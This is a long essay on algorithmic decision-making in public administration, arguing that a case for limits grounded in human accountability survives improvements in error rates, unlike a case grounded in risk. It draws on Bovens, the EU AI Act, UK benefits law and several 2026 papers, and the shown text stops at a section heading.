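# Why human accountability rather than error rates may justify limits on algorithmic decision-making in the public sector

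## Public decisions, error rates and accountability

Algorithmic decision-making in the public sector means that government bodies use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Tax offices, immigration services, police forces and benefits agencies all do it in some form. Some of their systems are decades old and do little more than arithmetic, while others are trained on past cases to predict what a person will do.

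People object to algorithmic decision-making in the public sector on two grounds. The first is that machines make mistakes, sometimes thousands at a time and sometimes mostly at the expense of one group. Risk-based regulation addresses this concern by tying limits to the likelihood and severity of harm. The second is that when the state imposes a decision on someone, a person should answer for it, even if the machine errs less often than officials do. The strength of this second objection depends on what counts as a public decision, what counts as an error, and what it means to answer for a decision.

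### What makes a decision public

A decision is public when someone makes it under a legal power, in the name of the citizens, with coercion or public money behind it. Refusing a claim for housing support is a public decision, and so is fining a shopkeeper. A bank's refusal of a loan may hurt the applicant just as much, but the bank lends its own money and the applicant can try another bank. A benefits claimant cannot take her claim to another state, and she must pay for the benefits office through her taxes. As a citizen, she is also one of the people in whose name the office refused her claim.

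A public body therefore has to be able to point to its authority for what it does, whereas a firm may turn a customer away without giving a reason, within limits such as discrimination law. Lawyers disagree about how far this requirement extends. *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action*, a study from the University of Otago, contrasts the view that public bodies need positive legal authority for whatever they do with the view that government keeps some residual freedom to act without it.

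Even a very wide power has limits. In the foreword to the Treasury Solicitor's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2006), a legal guide for British civil servants, the then head of the civil service quotes the opening of the first edition, from 1987. In that passage, an official granting licences on whatever conditions the minister "thinks fit" wrongly supposes that no court could interfere.

Such a power gives the decision-maker discretion, which is legal room to choose among outcomes that a rule does not settle in advance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, lists the usual signs of discretion, such as the word "may" in a statute or a standard that calls for judgement, like "fit and proper person". The facts alone do not settle a discretionary decision, because the decision-maker must also decide how much weight each fact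 deserves. In a benefits office, a rule normally sets the weekly rate of a pension, but whether to write off an overpayment because the claimant is seriously ill may well be a matter of discretion.

### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person or case with no meaningful human involvement. For example, a claimant fills in an online form, the system finds her ineligible, and the letter goes out before any official has seen her file. In decision support, a system scores, ranks or recommends, while an official formally decides. With the same claim, the system might warn an officer that the income looks too low, and the officer would then read the file, telephone the claimant and decide for herself.

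The phrase "no meaningful human involvement" comes from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which added it to British data protection law with effect from 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), consulted until 29 May on draft guidance about what makes involvement meaningful. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should review the decision while it can still be changed, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the data behind the result. This has to happen in every case, so spot checks do not count, and neither does having designed the system or entered the data. By these tests, an office is making automated decisions if its officer accepts every warning on her screen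 unread, even if the system is officially described as decision support.

The meaning of "automated decision making" varies between countries. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, applies the term to recommendations and case summaries too, in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). Agencies also care about what counts as an automated decision. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, the Department for Work and Pensions maintained at the time that it made no automated decisions and that its automated rules-based processing steps did not replace decisions. JUSTICE found that the automation was nonetheless leading to significant errors in many cases.

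Systems also differ in how they arrive at their output. Suppose the law sets a weekly payment of £100, less half of any earnings above £40. A programmer writes that formula into the code, a claimant who earns £60 gets £90, and anyone can check the result by hand. With a learning system, nobody writes the rule. Busuioc (2020) explains in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that developers feed an algorithm a large set of past cases, and the algorithm finds patterns that link the inputs to the outcomes, gives each feature a weight, and applies those weights to new cases. A benefits office might train one on old claims that investigators had marked as honest or fraudulent, and use it to give each new claim a risk score. The officer can read the score, but it may be hard for anyone to reconstruct why the claimant got it.

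Either kind of system can decide or merely advise. A formula can run unattended or suggest a figure to an officer, and a risk score can stop a payment by itself or prompt a home visit. According to the ICO's draft, however, a system that only applies a rule set by a human is not making a decision of its own, because the person who set the rule already made it. On that reasoning, parliament decided the £90 award and the computer merely carries it out. This reasoning suits a formula as simple as the one above better than it suits most benefit law, where someone in the agency has to turn an untidy statute into code and decide whatever the statute left open.

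Discretionary decisions are harder to automate lawfully. Australia's Administrative Review Council argued in 2004 that automated decision-making generally suits only the non-discretionary parts of a decision, because fixed criteria can stop a decision-maker from considering a case on its merits, which lawyers call fettering. The Commonwealth Ombudsman repeats the warning in its guide but adds that the courts have not clearly settled whether discretion must always be exercised by a human.

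### What an error rate counts

The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong by an agreed standard. A benefits office can err by denying money to someone who is entitled to it (a false refusal) or by paying someone who is not (a false award).

A single error rate does not distinguish wrongful refusals from wrongful payments. Suppose two systems each decide the same 1,000 claims, of which 800 are valid. The first refuses 40 valid claims and pays 10 invalid ones, while the second refuses 10 valid claims and pays 40 invalid ones. Both have an error rate of 5%, but the first turns away one entitled person in twenty and the second one in eighty. The second also pays a fifth of the invalid claims.

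An agency that uses a scoring system can change the balance between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments by moving the threshold at which a score leads to refusal. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, uses the example of a bank's credit scoring and lists both error rates and the reasonableness of the threshold among the things an organisation might have to defend. Testing cannot determine the right threshold, because it depends on how much worse it is to leave a family without money than to pay a claim that should have failed.

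An error rate also depends on who decides what counts as an error. For a decision under a rule, the legislature writes the rule, the agency applies it first, and a tribunal or court has the last word on its meaning. The correct decision applies the law, properly interpreted, to the true facts. An agency that checks its decisions against its own reading of the statute can report a very low error rate, but if a court later reads the statute differently, the agency may have been wrong in every case of a certain type. For a discretionary decision, several outcomes may be lawful. A court can strike down an unlawful outcome, but there is no set of correct answers for choosing among the lawful ones, so an error rate captures only part of what makes these decisions good or bad.

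Learning systems tend to introduce a different standard without anyone announcing it. If developers test a system by how well its output matches past recorded outcomes, a system that reproduces earlier officials' habits, including bad ones, will score well. Busuioc describes how this can become a feedback loop in policing: the algorithm wrongly marks an area as high in crime, more patrols go there and make more arrests, and the arrests become new data that seem to confirm the prediction.

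Binns asks whose standards should prevail when the organisation and the person affected disagree, and sees a problem with either answer. If the organisation's standards prevail, giving an account may become a formality. If the individual's always prevail, anyone with unusual enough views could object to even an accurate and responsible system. So to claim that a machine errs less often than officials, one must judge both by the same standard, and someone with the authority to do so must set it.

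### Bovens's account of accountability

In ordinary use, "accountability" is a vaguer word than "error". The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about the European Union, which critics often accused of accountability deficits, and he wanted a definition narrow enough to test whether a given official or agency was accountable.

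On this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor may be a single official or a whole organisation. The forum is the particular person or body to which the actor answers, such as a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement on the actor's account, and the actor may face consequences.

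Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of facing consequences. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction, even if never used, distinguishes giving an account from volunteering information. He deliberately uses the milder word "consequences" instead of "sanctions", since many ombudsmen get people redress without being able to punish anyone. Consequences can be a fine, a resignation or a ruined reputation, and a forum with a veto can also block or amend the decision.

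When a claimant appeals against a refusal, the agency is the actor in Bovens's model and the tribunal is the forum. The agency must explain the refusal, and the judge can ask why nobody looked at the payslips and set the refusal aside if the answer is poor. If a computer produced the refusal, it can print a list of factors, but it has no obligation to the tribunal, and the tribunal cannot impose consequences on it. Busuioc, who applies the model to AI, therefore keeps the role of actor for humans, namely the providers who build the systems and the public bodies that buy and use them.

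This does not show that a human has to take each decision. On Bovens's account, the actor can be an organisation, and an agency can appear before a tribunal to defend what its computer did. Anyone who wants to reserve a decision for a human official also needs to explain why the agency's defence would be inadequate.

### From the benefits office to the voters

In a parliamentary democracy, a chain of authorisation connects citizens to the official who handles a benefits claim. Voters delegate power to members of parliament, who delegate most of their authority to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Bovens observes that political accountability runs along the same chain in the opposite direction. The official answers to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at election time. Everyone in the middle of the chain is therefore both an actor, who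 answers to those above, and a forum, which holds those below to account.

English law linked officials' decisions to ministerial accountability in the 1943 Carltona case, which the UK Supreme Court sets out in *R v Adams*. A company argued that the order to requisition its factory was invalid because an official, the Assistant Secretary, had made the decision rather than the minister. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each in person, and that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. According to the judgment, reproduced in the case note *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, it is the minister "who must answer before Parliament" for what officials do under the minister's authority.

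Parliament later extended this arrangement to computers. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, a benefit decision may be made on behalf of the Secretary of State by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, takes this to presume human responsibility for the computer. It does, but the officer is responsible only for the computer's operation, which is a lesser responsibility than having decided the claim. In Australia, the OPC's drafting note is more specific, calling for a natural person, identified by position or title, to have ultimate responsibility for the decision. The law then usually treats the computer's decision as that person's. This person is typically a minister or agency head who will never have seen the case.

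Some accountability forums are outside the chain of delegation. Courts are not the officials' principals, because they did not delegate the power in question, but they can compel an agency to explain itself. They also judge it against detailed legal standards, which is why Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous type. Ombudsmen take up complaints, and audit offices examine how agencies spend money and whether the spending works. Neither is the agency's superior, and most have few powers to enforce their recommendations. Their influence comes mainly from reporting to a minister or to parliament, who can put pressure on the agency. An ombudsman's finding that a benefits computer has applied the rules incorrectly may therefore have no effect until someone higher in the chain acts on it.

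### Transparency, legal liability and moral blame

Bovens and Busuioc both treat transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require agencies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the kinds of personal information used in them. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommends that agencies also publish a list of the decisions for which they use automation. Both measures help, because a claimant who does not know that a computer refused her claim can hardly ask about it. But a published list is not addressed to any particular forum, and nobody has to appear before one to defend it. A list also falls short of publicity, the requirement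 that a decision rest on reasons available to the people it affects.

Legal liability overlaps with accountability, since courts are one of the forums that can hold an agency to account and damages are one of the possible consequences. In practice, though, one can occur without the other. An agency can settle a compensation claim without giving any explanation, and a minister can lose office over a scheme that broke no law.

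Accountability also differs from moral blame. Bovens describes a hierarchical arrangement in which the minister takes complete responsibility towards the outside world while the staff stay behind the minister's "broad shoulders". This helps parliament, which would otherwise struggle to find out who among the many people in a department did what. But it is a crude way to assign blame, and Bovens thinks it morally better to judge each official on what he or she contributed. A minister can owe parliament an explanation for a refusal she never saw and could not have prevented, while a contractor's programmer who carelessly set the wrong threshold may deserve most of the blame yet have no public forum to answer to.

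## Asking whether the objection survives a more accurate machine

One way to tell the two objections apart is to suppose that the machine errs less often than officials do, and then ask what the objector still minds. Say that a benefits office's staff get 8% of claims wrong, while a new system gets 2% of the same claims wrong by the same standard. The system wrongly refuses fewer people, wrongly pays fewer people, and does better for every group of claimants, including those whom officials treated worst. Such a system need not exist, because the example is only meant to set error aside for a moment.

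Yao (2026) uses the same device in discussing education in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* Yao observes that if the case for learning rests only on the failures of today's AI, each technical improvement appears to weaken it. Yao therefore imagines an AI that performs any specified task flawlessly but has no authority to choose the goals or settle who must answer for the result. The equivalent in a benefits office is a system that applies the statute correctly to the true facts, while parliament still writes the statute.

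The supposition of a more accurate machine suits rule-bound decisions best. For a discretionary decision, "more accurate" can only mean that the machine gets the facts wrong less often and chooses fewer unlawful outcomes. Someone who dislikes the idea of a machine deciding whether to write off a sick claimant's overpayment may be objecting to something no error rate measures.

### Four complaints and a lower error rate

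The objection from bias largely disappears if the system errs less than officials do for every group, because no group is then worse off. People can still object to how the errors are spread. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims from native speakers and 12% from everyone else, while the system wrongly refuses 1% and 4%. Both groups gain, but the second group's risk of wrongful refusal goes from slightly higher than the first's to four times as high. A claimant in the second group may fairly resent this, though developers could meet her complaint by lowering the 4% rate.

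Greater accuracy also removes most of the unpredictability. If a system nearly always applies the law correctly to the true facts, anyone who knows both can predict its decisions. The 2% of decisions it still gets wrong could be more harmful than they seem, because one fault in a program can affect thousands of files before anyone notices, whereas tired officials tend to make scattered mistakes. But this concern is about the size and pattern of the harm, which better testing or a slower introduction would reduce.

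People object to opacity for two reasons. The first is that it hides errors. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main law on AI, says that people often cannot find out why a system reached its result, so it is hard to tell whether someone applying for a public benefit has been unfairly disadvantaged. This objection weakens as errors become rarer. The second reason is that people may be unable to get an explanation even when a decision is correct. In an example from Yao's essay, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but nobody she can reach can explain why the rule takes the form it does. Greater accuracy would not help her, but a system that could give her a full and truthful explanation might help a good deal. This objection therefore survives a fall in the error rate but may not survive every kind of technical progress.

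Greater accuracy does not resolve the complaint that nobody answers for the decision. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that improving a system changes what it does, "not who answers for it". If the error rate falls from 8% to 2%, a claimant whom the system correctly refuses still has no official she can question, and nobody has to justify the refusal to a tribunal.

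If an objection survives the test, that shows only that a lower error rate does not answer it. The objection may still be a bad one, since a mere dislike of computers would also survive. Nor does it follow that an official must make each decision, because the agency itself may be able to answer for those decisions.

### How a risk-based justification works

A risk-based justification for a limit starts from the harm a system might do. *Administration by algorithm* (Bannister and Connolly, 2020), a framework for managing the risks of public-sector algorithms, traces the usual way of thinking about risk to Cunningham, who in 1967 split it into uncertainty and consequences. The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

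The simplest version multiplies the probability of an error by the harm it causes. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a family £900 on average before an appeal corrects it, and the system wrongly refuses 2 claims in every 100. The expected harm is then £18 per claim. A check that costs £5 per claim and halves the wrongful refusals prevents £9 of harm, so it is worth adding. A second £5 check that lowers the rate only from 1% to 0.8% would prevent £1.80 of harm, so the office stops after the first check and accepts the remaining £9 per claim, which regulators call the residual risk.

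The AI Act has the same structure as a system that puts a price on wrongful refusals, although it does not require regulators to set a price and few would. Both involve estimating the harm, matching duties to it, reducing it as far as is reasonable, and accepting what is left.

### The EU AI Act

The 2024 Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the top level, it bans nine practices, including social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and live biometric identification by the police in public places. High-risk systems, the second level, are lawful, but the companies that build them and the bodies that use them have extensive duties. Systems at the third level have transparency duties. The great majority of systems fall into the fourth level, which the Act leaves alone.

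Decisions about public benefits are high-risk, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives worked examples of the systems this covers. A system that assesses a claim for unemployment benefit is high-risk even if it only makes a recommendation to a case handler. A tool that flags applications for possible fraud is also high-risk. So is a chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about a particular person's claim, even though the handler "remains responsible" in the ordinary sense and can decide either way. The high-risk duties do not apply to a chatbot that only supplies facts from the file, such as the claimant's age. Nor do they apply to a tool that summarises medical reports, provided that the handler must review the relevant information in the reports.

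In these examples, the Commission judges a system by how much it influences the outcome. That is the right test if the concern is harm, because a claimant can lose her benefit through bad legal advice whether or not an official signs the letter. Someone concerned about accountability would instead distinguish offices where an official really decides from offices where no official does.

The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the current form of the main tool for high-risk systems, a risk management process. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and keep revising the estimate as data come in from actual use. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot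 remove, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. Before the system goes on the market, the provider tests it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. Someone must also judge the residual risk to be acceptable.

Article 9 covers only those risks that better design or better technical information can reasonably reduce. Redesigning the software cannot produce an official who has to appear before a tribunal, so the lack of such an official falls outside the Article 9 process. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives examples of the risks that the high-risk duties address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. These examples include three of the four common complaints, but not the complaint that nobody answers for the decision.

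Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limitations, staying aware that they may rely on it too much, overriding its output and stopping it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the aim of this oversight as preventing or minimising risks, and requires the measures to be proportionate to those risks. Article 14 does not require a person to take the decision, and restrictions on solely automated decisions come from a different law, Article 22 of the GDPR. If overseers introduced more errors than they caught, the stated aim of Article 14 would not justify keeping them.

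Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, where a system picks a person out by face or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A rule built on accountability would probably have started with these fields, because they are where the state uses force against individuals most directly.

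### When the Act's duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but do not apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final version came into force on 27 July 2026. It was the first formal set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

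| What applies | From |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| A ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as benefits decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

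A system already in use before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes its design. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest. A benefits office that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for almost three years before the duties apply.

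The delay happened largely because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard had come out by October 2026. The legislators reasoned that compliance would cost far more without standards, and that keeping the original date was not worth the extra cost. Weighing protection against cost in this way is normal in a risk-based scheme.

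### Precaution under uncertainty

Assuming that a machine is more accurate means assuming that its error rate is known, which no agency knows at the outset. If a trial of 500 claims finds 10 errors, the observed rate is 2%, but with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. If officials err in 3% of cases, the trial does not establish that the machine is better. It is even weaker evidence about small groups, because a minority with 20 claims in the trial might have had no errors by luck.

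Some errors never appear in the statistics. Bannister and Connolly give the example of a system that screens job applicants. If it accepts a poor candidate, the employer finds out, but if it rejects an outstanding one, nobody learns of the mistake. Similarly, if a benefits claimant is wrongly refused and does not appeal, the refusal will usually be recorded as correct.

A precautionary argument holds that if the likelihood of harm is unknown, and the harm could be severe or hard to undo, a government should limit the system first and relax the limit as evidence accumulates. Bannister and Connolly, drawing on Floridi and colleagues, add that harms may build up and become entrenched as agencies hand over more functions, which is a reason to go slowly even when each step looks safe.

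The precautionary argument is still an argument from consequences, and enough evidence can answer it. After 50,000 claims with the same 2% error rate, the plausible range narrows to between 1.9% and 2.1%, which leaves little uncertainty about the error rate to justify caution. Anyone arguing for precaution must also count the harm done by waiting. If officials get 8% of claims wrong, every month of further trials leaves some families without money that a better system would have paid them.

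### What would defeat each justification

If a large and careful trial showed that the office's 2% system errs less than officials for every group, it would defeat a limit based on the system's error rate. It might even justify restricting the officials instead, if risk decides the matter. The same trial would not affect a limit based on accountability. Defeating that limit would require showing that somebody already answers for the system's decisions, or that no such answer is owed for this type of decision. For example, a named officer might have to explain each disputed refusal to the tribunal, have the power to reverse it, and face consequences if the explanation is poor. The accountability objection can therefore be tested, but with evidence about how the office works rather than the system's test scores.

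Risks and gaps in accountability also need different remedies. A risk calls for whatever reduces the harm, such as better data, a different threshold for refusal, or a second system that checks the first. None of these gives the claimant anyone to question. Closing a gap in accountability means giving a person or body the duty to explain, the power to put things right and something to lose. Depending on the decision, that might require a better appeal, a named officer in charge of the system, or a reserved decision, which the law requires a human official to take. Each remedy can leave the other problem as bad as before. For example, an official who signs every letter and defends each one in person may still turn away twice as many entitled people as the machine would.

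If a legislature limits algorithmic decision-making only because the systems make errors, the case for the limit should weaken as they improve, and the legislature should expect agencies to ask for its repeal. Greater accuracy does not weaken the case for a limit based on accountability, though other considerations may still outweigh it. If having officials make the decisions meant that thousands of people waited a year for money they needed for food, most people would reconsider the limit.

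Whether the duty can reasonably be postponed also depends on its purpose. If it is meant to reduce harm, delaying it until the standards are ready may be sensible, provided the harm in the meantime is tolerable. But if citizens are entitled to have someone answer for decisions about them, people whose claims a system decides before the duty begins have gone without that, even if every decision was correct.

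### Accountability as a means and as something owed

Accountability can itself be defended for its consequences. Suppose a tribunal keeps asking why the system refuses people who are paid weekly, and the agency discovers that the software misreads weekly payslips. The agency corrects the fault and the error rate falls. This is a good reason to value accountability, but it treats accountability as a form of quality control, so the case depends on how well accountability reduces errors compared with the alternatives.

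Suppose the agency also has an automatic audit that finds and corrects errors faster and more reliably than any tribunal, ombudsman or parliamentary committee. If accountability matters only because it reduces errors, the tribunal is now a needless expense and the government may as well close it. Anyone who would still object must think accountability has another purpose. Engin and colleagues treat error correction, which they call revisability, as a separate requirement from accountability.

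Suppose a club treasurer has never made a mistake and every member knows it. Most people would still expect her to present the accounts at the annual meeting and take questions, because the money belongs to the members and she spends it on their behalf. If she said her record made questions pointless, they would feel she had misunderstood her position. The claim that a public office owes citizens accountability rests on the same reasoning: the office acts in their name and with their money, so it must answer to them whether or not it has erred.

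A sceptic will say that members learned to expect accounts only because treasurers make mistakes and sometimes steal, and that in this imaginary case the reason for the habit is gone. The example cannot refute that, but it does help people find out what they believe. Those who feel that nothing would be lost by closing the tribunal were probably objecting to the risks all along, even if they called their concern "accountability".

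Some arguments from consequences still hold as machines improve. Yao worries that when a system keeps producing good results, staff get less practice at the judgement they would need to question it, until a caseworker can no longer explain an eligibility decision. A more accurate machine would increase this danger, but the objection is still a prediction about harm, and an agency could respond by training its staff and checking whether they keep the skill. So supposing a lower error rate is not enough to identify the objections that rest on something owed. We must also suppose that the system has no other bad effects.

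Writers on the subject often combine a claim about the effects of accountability with a claim that citizens are owed it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because "performance doesn't guarantee recognition". Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief among the governed that those in power exercise it rightfully. One reason to want that belief is practical, since people who hold it comply and cooperate more readily. This part of the argument is about effects. If the public came to trust a system that nobody answered for, this reason for demanding accountability would disappear, but the claim that citizens are owed an answer would remain. Yet Abiri also writes that agencies which weaken reason-giving and appeals undermine the state's right to govern through law, which sounds much more like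 a claim about what citizens are owed.

### Where the Act mixes its grounds

The AI Act is less purely risk-based than its four levels suggest, most clearly in its bans. The Commission classifies the banned practices as an "unacceptable risk", but the preamble to the 2026 amendments also describes them as contradicting Union values and violating fundamental rights. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, goes further in *Prohibited practices*, saying that they "inherently violate" those rights and values. If a practice is inherently wrong, nobody needs to estimate its error rate, and making it more accurate does not make it more acceptable.

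This ground is independent of error, but it is not accountability. Social scores compiled by hand, by an official who defended them in parliament every year, would wrong people in much the same way as scores compiled by computer. The newest ban is mixed. It forbids anyone to use AI to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which is a matter of principle. For companies that supply general image generators, it depends on whether such images are a foreseeable result and whether the safeguards against them are adequate, which is ordinary risk management.

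The Act also counts damage to fundamental rights as a harm, alongside damage to health and safety. A defender could argue that the Act therefore already covers accountability, since people have a right to challenge what the state does to them. But once a right is part of a risk assessment, assessors judge how likely and how serious a violation would be, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone entitled to an answer would not normally accept that the state has met its obligation because they were unlikely to need one.

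The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amending regulation also cites accountability as a reason for registering certain AI systems. Some systems fall within a high-risk category but are exempt from the duties because they pose no significant risk of harm. Their providers must still enter them in an EU database, which the preamble calls crucial for market surveillance and "public accountability". A purely risk-based scheme would have less reason to track systems it has classed as harmless. However, an entry only shows that a system exists, and the same regulation reduced the information an entry must contain.

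## Establishing who must answer for a decision

To justify keeping a decision for a human official, the accountability objection has to get from what the state owes its citizens to a rule about who decides. Many versions stop halfway, at the weaker conclusion that somebody must answer for what the computer does. The full argument has five premises:

1. Public decisions use power that belongs to the citizens, so whoever uses it owes them an answer.
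2. Answering means that citizens, or bodies acting for them, can question whoever is responsible and can sanction, overrule or remove them.
3. A computer system cannot answer in this sense, but a person or a body of people can.
4. For some decisions, the state owes an answer about the particular case, and an answer about the system that decided it is not enough.
5. Only someone who took the decision can give that answer.

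If all five claims are true, a human must make those decisions. The first three show only that some person or body must answer for every public decision, including those a computer makes. An agency could accept that and still automate any decision, as long as someone answered for the results. A defender of automation therefore has most to gain by disputing the last two.

### Good rule by people who do not answer

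Someone who values government only for its results will doubt that it owes citizens an answer when the results are good. Loi and Spielkamp (2021) respond with an imaginary case in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*. A company supplies a government with software that influences important decisions about the public, and officials have little idea how it works. The company's chief executive is a more sensitive social thinker than anyone in the government. She has the software apply ethically and economically sounder principles than the ones officials asked for, and the community ends up better off.

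Loi and Spielkamp compare this to an undemocratic government that promotes its people's welfare better than a democratic one would. They argue from non-instrumental democratic theory, which values self-government for its own sake. On that theory, the citizens live under a benign technocracy, because someone they cannot call to account has chosen the principles that govern them. This is true even if they would never have questioned that person, because they were entitled to do so. Loi and Spielkamp admit that some people will find this unpersuasive, especially if the public is uninterested in such debates or not skilled enough to take part.

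The example is persuasive partly because the chief executive does wrong by supplying different principles from those the government asked for. People would object to an official who did the same. Suppose instead that the software applies exactly the rules parliament enacted, that officials understand it, and that it makes fewer mistakes than they do. "Technocracy" describes this case much less well, because elected people chose the principles and can change them. The example supports requiring someone answerable to citizens to choose the principles and know what the software does with them, but it doesn't support requiring an official to take each decision.

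Loi and Spielkamp do not draw that conclusion either. They think a government could meet its duty through auditors if the law entitles the auditors to ask specific questions and get truthful answers, a public authority such as a court can impose sanctions, and the auditors are accountable in turn. The last condition matters because an auditor who is one of the few people able to understand the software could easily become another unaccountable expert. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the usual remedies for opaque systems, such as publishing how they work, are meant to empower people but create new forms of dependence between AI experts, officials and the public.

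### What answering requires

Engin and colleagues set out four requirements for legitimate authority. Accountability requires a person or institution that is responsible for the authority's use and that others can sanction, remove or overrule. Traceable authority requires an unbroken chain of authorisation from the decision back to the people in whose name the state makes it. Consent means that the authority comes from those subject to it, and that they can in practice understand and shape the arrangements. Revisability means that people can contest a decision and reach a human with the authority to correct it.

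Answerable ministers, elections, courts and appeals met these requirements in what the paper calls industrial-era government. Digital systems can break this chain of accountability for reasons largely unrelated to who takes the decision. A state may make decisions using infrastructure it does not control and a system trained on data whose origin it cannot check. Responsibility can also lie partly with a government that does not run the service. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules for AI systems used in them, so a Scottish patient's complaint may belong partly in Edinburgh and partly in London.

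Engin and colleagues' claim that the four requirements fail together wherever the chain is broken seems too strong. A tribunal can reverse a computer's refusal even if nobody in the agency ever answers for it, so a decision can be revisable without anyone being accountable for it. Consent also doesn't distinguish decisions by computers from decisions by officials, since no claimant agreed to the particular official who handles her file. If she consented at all, she did so through Parliament, which lets ministers act through officials and, in the Social Security Act 1998, let them use computers too.

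A government also could not get a better sort of consent by having a model work out what citizens want. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines AI tools that summarise a population's opinions, and argues that there is no definite collective will for such tools to discover. The paper accepts using the summaries to guide public debate, but not to make binding decisions.

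The accountability requirement is also looser than it first appears. Engin and colleagues, like Bovens, accept "a human agent or institution". An agency can be penalized by losing its money, its powers or its director, so it could meet this requirement even if a computer made every decision. When Engin and colleagues restate the requirement as a principle, they say responsibility must rest with "identifiable humans", but the person who answers for a decision still need not have made it.

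### Inspecting a system and questioning a person

An agency can log a system's outputs, examine its logic and audit its performance. Engin and colleagues welcome these checks, but they distinguish a system whose outputs people can inspect from an agent who bears responsibility. They argue that authorisation is a relationship between humans, so a chain of authorisation that ends in a computer does not lead to a responsible person. They do not claim that human judgement is better, and they regard that question as unresolved.

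It may be possible to reconstruct exactly what a system did even though no institution has to respond to the person it affected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports an audit of 63 publicly visible artefacts connected with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Records of what an agent had done were far easier to inspect than arrangements for contesting its actions or recovering from them.

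A system that can foresee the results of its decisions is in the same position. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that predicting consequences is different from bearing them. A benefits system might predict that a wrongful refusal will cost the agency money on appeal, and might decide differently as a result, but the system has no money or job of its own to lose.

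On Bovens's definition, an actor faces consequences because a forum has judged the account it owed. Retraining a system or switching it off looks a lot like sanction and removal, and retraining may well work better than a reprimand if sanctions matter only because they improve later behaviour. But engineers who retrain software are repairing it, and the repair does not give the claimant an answer.

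It is less certain that machines will always be unable to answer for decisions. Loi and Spielkamp limit the claim to machines that lack the features needed for human-level agency. Engin and colleagues treat it as permanent, but they mostly assert, rather than argue, that authorisation is a human relationship. Legislators today can rely on the weaker claim, because current benefits computers have no duty to a tribunal and nothing to lose.

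An older argument for limits depends much more on what machines are like. In the 1970s, Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues acknowledge him as a predecessor but do not rely on these defects. If a future system treated bereaved claimants more gently and sensibly than most officials do, a follower of Weizenbaum would have to say that it was only imitating compassion or give up the objection, but the accountability argument would be unaffected. Weizenbaum's reasoning also counts against callous and foolish officials, whom the accountability argument allows to decide as long as they answer for their decisions.

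But the accountability argument leaves out something Weizenbaum noticed. A woman who asks an office to write off her debt because she is dying may want the person deciding to understand what it is to die, and may not care whom parliament could dismiss over a refusal.

### The non-delegable core

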